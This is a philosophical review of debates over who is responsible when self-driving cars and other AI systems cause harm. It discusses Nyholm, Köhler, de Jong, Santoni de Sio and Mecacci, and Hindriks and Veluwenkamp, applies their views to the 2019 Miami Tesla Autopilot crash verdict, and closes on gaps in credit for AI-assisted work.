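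Köhler's reply has two weaknesses. He presents Nyholm as claiming that supervised agency is enough for collaboration, but the example of the child with the toys shows that Nyholm doesn't believe this. This matters little, because in the driver case the person also sets the goal, and there is still no need for a shared intention. The more serious weakness is that Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together, not necessary, and still does so in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022). Failing to meet them therefore doesn't prove that the driver and the car aren't acting together. Köhler has shown that Nyholm needs an account of collaboration that a car can satisfy, and that the best-known accounts don't provide one.

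### Dogs, horses and cars

Köhler instead holds that people use self-driving cars as instruments. People already use agents in this way when they ride horses or train dogs to find drugs. The animals can't be responsible for what they do, but established norms apply to the people who sell and use them.

A seller of attack dogs has to train them well enough for the job, make sure users can control them, and tell buyers about the risks. A user has to know those risks, check that the dog has the right training, and keep it from harming bystanders. Köhler thinks similar norms apply to the makers and users of self-driving cars. These norms should be even stricter, because people have more control over a machine than over a dog. Anyone who breaks them is responsible if the car then causes harm.

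On this view, whether the instrument is an agent makes no difference to responsibility. Köhler compares using a dog with using an indeterministic machine when each has a 5% chance of harming a bystander, and sees no moral difference. This comparison is very close to Nyholm's own example of the randomising machine. Nyholm could perhaps have argued from that example to human responsibility without working out what kind of agent a car is.

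Köhler also answers the worry about unpredictability. Sometimes nobody can predict at all what a machine will do. That is harmless in a chess engine, but anyone who sends out an armed robot that unpredictable is reckless and so responsible for the result. A self-driving car should be much more reliable, but nobody can completely rule out a crash. The same is true of a well-trained attack dog, which might still harm someone. Users who knowingly take such a risk are often responsible, depending on how large it was, how bad the outcome could be, and whether the designers did their part.

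If the risk was low and everyone took due care, Köhler would call the crash an accident for which no one is responsible, but not a responsibility gap. He seems to disagree with Nyholm, who says there should be no real doubt that the humans involved bear significant responsibility. Köhler's view is more plausible for an individual crash, but it doesn't really address Matthias's worry that learning machines would make blameless accidents routine.

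### What is left of the collaboration

If Köhler is right, Nyholm can no longer call this collaboration, and he loses his reason for using theories of joint action to decide who is responsible. He can still conclude that people are responsible, and he can keep his five questions, which Köhler says are exactly what one would ask about an instrument. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, also sides with Köhler. Robots may help people with simple joint tasks, such as lifting furniture onto a truck, but Miller thinks they are, or ought to be, instruments under human control.

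The label may also do practical harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies Bratman's conditions to AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and finds only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Users often mistake this for real shared activity, so they trust the system more and supervise it less. A driver who thinks of the car as a partner might do the same, but supervised driving depends on the driver paying attention. Yao also notes that a California law, AB 316, prevents those who develop, modify or use an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, a rule that doesn't require a theory of collaboration.

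Nyholm doesn't seem to have answered Köhler in print. The obvious place would have been chapter 3 of *Humans and Robots* (2020), on collaborative agency, but he had probably finished the book before Köhler's article came out in August 2020. In a review, Sand (2020) says the book keeps both the comparison with parents and children and the collaborative model.

The book suggests a possible reply. According to another reviewer, Morales (2023), Nyholm treats robot agency as a distinct kind of agency, with different standards from human agency. Nyholm could say that collaboration with a robot is also distinct, and needn't meet the conditions philosophers worked out for two people. But he would have to say what conditions it does meet, and what we can learn from them about responsibility that we wouldn't learn by treating the car as a tool.

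## Who is responsible when a self-driving car does harm?

Whether people collaborate with self-driving cars or simply use them, someone still has to work out who answers for a crash. Nyholm offers no rule for this in his 2017 paper. He lists five questions to ask about a car that is driving itself:

1. Who is supervising and controlling it?
2. Who can start it, take over from it, or at least stop it?
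3. Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
4. Who is in a better position to observe how it behaves on the road?
5. Who understands how it works, at least in broad outline?

The answers should help to find the responsibility locus, the person or group chiefly responsible for the car's conduct. Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles matter too, because people can be responsible for things they don't directly control. For example, the owner of a building may be responsible for a loose roof tile he has never touched.

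Nyholm asks the same questions about military robots, but expects them to be easier to answer because the officers and engineers share a purpose. The owner of a car and the company that updates its software may not be working together.

### Answers that point to different people

Roos de Jong, a researcher at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, bases her reply to Nyholm on that difficulty in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*. Suppose one person can stop the car, another can update its software, a third is best placed to monitor it, and it drives the way a fourth person prefers. If these people were a team, they might share responsibility for what they did together. But the owner and the company each collaborate only with the car, and their interests may differ. If the car crashes on the way to the grocery store because of where it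 was at that moment, it is unclear whether to blame the person who sent it there or the people behind the navigation software.

One remedy would be to make a single party answer for whatever the machine does, as a commander answers for soldiers. Danaher called this command responsibility and had three doubts about it. People may find it unfair to blame a company for a crash it could hardly have anticipated. Such a strict standard might also discourage companies from developing useful robots. And the standard is difficult to impose on a loose network of firms with no clear hierarchy.

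De Jong leaves the second doubt aside, though she notes that Volvo, Google and Mercedes had already announced they would accept full responsibility for collisions their autonomous cars caused. She develops the first doubt into a dilemma. If the law keeps the strict standard, it will sometimes punish more harshly than people think anyone deserves, and if it relaxes the standard, the blame may be too small for the harm. Nyholm could spread the blame over everyone involved, but then the shares have to add up to the right total, and someone has to find out who did what.

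De Jong treats Nyholm as proposing something close to command responsibility, but he gives questions to ask case by case and warns against treating all cases alike. Her worry about totals is also doubtful. If two mechanics each skip the same brake check, and either would have found the fault, each seems as much to blame as if the other hadn't been there. Blame can therefore exceed any fixed total as well as fall short of it. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, does define a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people can bear and how much strong intuitions call for. But Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. De Jong's practical worry is stronger, because it can be very hard to find out who did what among dozens of suppliers.

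### A verdict in Miami

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and most of it to the driver. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a report by the electric-car site Electrek.

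Nyholm's paper and de Jong's reply both predate the verdict, so applying the five questions to it goes beyond what either of them wrote. The first two questions point to McGee, who was supposed to supervise the car and could have braked. The third points mainly to Tesla, which programmed how Autopilot drives, although McGee chose to use it on that road. The fourth points to both McGee, who could watch the car on that trip, and Tesla, which was better placed to study how drivers in general used Autopilot. On the fifth, Tesla understood the system far better, but Nyholm asks only for a broad understanding, and a driver needs very little of that to know he should watch the road.

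De Jong is therefore right that the questions can point to different people with no common plan. The questions also aren't weighted, so nobody could have derived 33 per cent from them. But the divided answers didn't leave a responsibility gap, because the jury found two parties at fault. Courts award punitive damages to punish, not to compensate, so the verdict also gave those who wanted punishment a target, at least in law.

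The jury's percentages had to add up to 100 because they determined who owed what. Other parts of the award depended on legislation. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million. They argue that Florida law sets this limit and that excessive awards hold back useful innovation, which is close to Danaher's second doubt. Earlier that year a Florida senator had proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee. If such a law had applied to the crash, Tesla might have owed less, but its moral blame would have been the same.

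Tesla's moral responsibility depends on what people at the company knew and what they could have changed. Investigators of the 2016 crash had reported in 2017 that Tesla's design let drivers disengage for long stretches, so by 2019 the company could foresee that drivers would stop paying attention. McGee's part is easier to judge. He didn't need unusual vigilance to leave a phone where it was, even though few people can stay alert for hours when nothing happens.

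### Four gaps and a standard of control

McGee could have stopped the car. Nyholm concedes that there could be real responsibility gaps for machines that nobody can stop or update, and he wants a separate account of those machines. He doesn't want fears about them to shape how people assign responsibility for the cars they can control. He considers it imperative to build cars and weapons that people can at least stop.

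However, being able to stop a machine may not be enough. As de Jong points out, Matthias could agree that someone can always switch off a learning machine and still say that doing so is sometimes unrealistic.

Nyholm returned to the subject of control in a chapter from his Utrecht years, *Responsibility Gaps, Value Alignment, and Meaningful Human Control over Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Value alignment means getting an AI system to behave in line with human values. It can't fill every responsibility gap, because a car might drive just as a sensible person would want and still, on a bad day, kill somebody without anyone being in a position to answer for it. Meaningful human control is supposed to cover both needs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, state its two conditions:

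- Tracking: the whole system, including the people and organisations in it, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use knows well enough what it can and can't do. The same person also understands that others may hold him or her responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

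A car can meet the first condition without the second. Tracing is meant to prevent scapegoating and impunity. In scapegoating, people blame a driver who had no fair chance to avoid the crash. In impunity, managers have the technical means to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, while drivers who are motivated to prevent them lack the skill.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that earlier writers ran together four different gaps:

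- In a culpability gap, people contribute to an avoidable harm but all have a legitimate excuse, such as that they couldn't have predicted it. This is the gap Matthias described.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own conduct to each other. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why an AI system arrived at the diagnosis she is passing on.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software that it uses.
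- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

All of these gaps can arise without learning machines. Long before such machines existed, bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps when many people each contributed a little to a bad result.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the 2018 Uber crash to show what their approach adds. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, who could have intervened and failed to. But Uber chose to test features that weren't yet safe on public roads, and the authorities in Arizona allowed the tests to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber and the authorities both bear some moral culpability, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation. Nyholm's five questions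 would probably identify Uber as responsible. They would be less likely to identify Arizona, which neither supervised the car nor understood it, unless his addition about roles covers regulators.

The fourth gap fits the label poorly, because somebody is still responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who sincerely believes it isn't her job to limit the harm her products do. If she is wrong and ought to have known better, she has failed to meet a responsibility, as people often do, and she is responsible for the harm.

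### Whether there are any gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some of the harm machines do is blameless, and that where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, explain indirect blame with a drunk driver. By the time he crashes, he may no longer be able to control the car, but he is still to blame because he could have decided, while sober, not to drive. With a fully autonomous car, the earlier mistake may be someone else's, such as an engineer who was negligent months before. They also criticise the habit of asking how much blame a human would deserve for doing what the machine did, as Sparrow does with his war crimes charge. A machine that can't respond to moral reasons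 is more like a young child, and nobody thinks something is missing when a young child isn't blamed.

They also offer an argument that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent:

1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting for what a machine did, but there is nobody to blame.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
3. Nobody can have a reason to do what can't be done.
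4. So wherever blame is fitting, there is somebody to blame, and there can't be a gap.

This argument works against the definition in the first step, but a weaker definition avoids it. If a gap is a case in which someone *seems* to be responsible and nobody is, the appearance can be false. Da Silva's definition avoids the argument in the same way, because it refers to intuitions. Danaher's retribution gap also avoids it, because people can want to punish somebody whether or not they have a good reason to. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other conceptions of the gap are useful, and say that they are concerned with the one on which responsibility really is lacking.

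They think the real problem is a control gap. An agent has one when its actual control over what it does is weaker than the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. A car can't be moved by moral reasons, but its makers can design it to act as if it were. How well it must do so depends on risk. An agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its kind. A drunk driver has a control gap, while a careful driver dazzled by the sun does not, even if someone dies. By this definition, McGee himself had one while he was reaching for his phone. Makers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps in machines, which they can do through safety engineering or meaningful human control.

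This puts the emphasis on prevention, where it probably does more good. But it depends heavily on somebody setting an acceptable level of risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem for a similar proposal by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who would accept some blameless accidents as long as the risk was as low as technology allowed. Engineers might honestly believe they had met the standard when a well-informed public would disagree. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp face the same problem if they leave the decision to engineers.

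One of the two, Veluwenkamp, later became less hostile to the concept. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp 2025) still calls it defective but proposes replacing it with two narrower concepts. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame, and a control misalignment exists when control is badly distributed. De Jong's network of suppliers mainly creates an epistemic gap. In the Miami case the jury identified two parties, so the more serious question is whether Tesla left too much control to drivers who were likely to stop paying attention.

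Veluwenkamp's account is the most useful of the three for working out responsibility after a crash, because better records can solve the first problem he describes, while only better design can solve the second. His account seems to leave out the duty to explain oneself, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci rightly include. None of the three gives much support to the fear that self-driving cars will routinely leave nobody to blame. Even Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who take culpability gaps seriously, think a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road is culpable for what it does.

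### Credit for good outcomes

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), Danaher and Nyholm argue that achievement is part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation can take it away. A doctor who passes on a correct diagnosis from an AI system has helped her patient, but she may not have achieved much herself. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap and treat it as the reverse of the familiar gap in responsibility for harm, since it concerns good outcomes.

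Nyholm went on to ask who deserves praise. He calls a good outcome produced with AI a positive responsibility gap if no person deserves credit for it. In a February 2024 talk, he described three asymmetries between praise and blame: people have different incentives to claim credit and to accept blame, the conditions for deserving the two differ, and as a result positive and negative gaps are not equally easy to fill. In *AI and the Risk of Undermining Human Responsibility*, he says that positive gaps are harder to fill. People earn praise by showing things like talent, effort and sensitivity to reasons, and they lose the chance to show them when they hand the task to a machine.

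HIDA's *AI, Responsibility Gaps, and Asymmetries between Credit and Blame* (2025) announces a lecture in which Nyholm argued that praise for what AI produces is typically harder to deserve than blame. One of its examples is AI-written text. Suppose Clara asks a language model for an article about a common painkiller, skims the result and publishes it under her own name. If the article is clear and accurate, readers benefit, but Clara deserves little praise because she has shown hardly any talent or effort. If it gives the wrong dose and a reader falls ill, she is to blame because she published medical advice without checking it. She did the same thing in both cases, but carelessness was enough to deserve blame, while praise would have required her to do something well.

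Clara will also be tempted to present the good article as her own work and to blame the model for the bad one. A publisher can deal with the second temptation by requiring authors to take responsibility for everything they submit. This gives Clara a duty to check and fills the gap in blame, but no similar rule can make her deserve praise.

In *The Future of Human Responsibility*, Nyholm (2025) keeps the first two asymmetries, in people's incentives and in the criteria for praise and blame, and argues that any account of responsibility gaps must consider them.

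The example is a little unfair to Clara because it makes her careless. If she had spent a week checking the dose against medical sources and rewriting the unclear passages, she would deserve credit for that work. If an error had slipped through that no reasonable author could have found, she would deserve little or no blame. The philosopher Susan Wolf argued in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) that blame is in one respect harder to deserve than praise. She thought that people who do the right thing for the right reasons can deserve praise even if they couldn't have done otherwise, but that people deserve blame only if they could have. Nyholm can accept this, since someone who leaves the work to a machine may not have done it for any reasons of their own. But it suggests that his asymmetry holds only for people who leave most of the work to AI, not for everyone who uses it.

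If negligent engineers can be indirectly to blame for a crash they never saw, then talented engineers should be able to earn some indirect praise for a good article their model wrote, even if they never read it. That would fill only part of the positive gap, because they would deserve praise for building a model that writes well, not for what this particular article says about painkillers.
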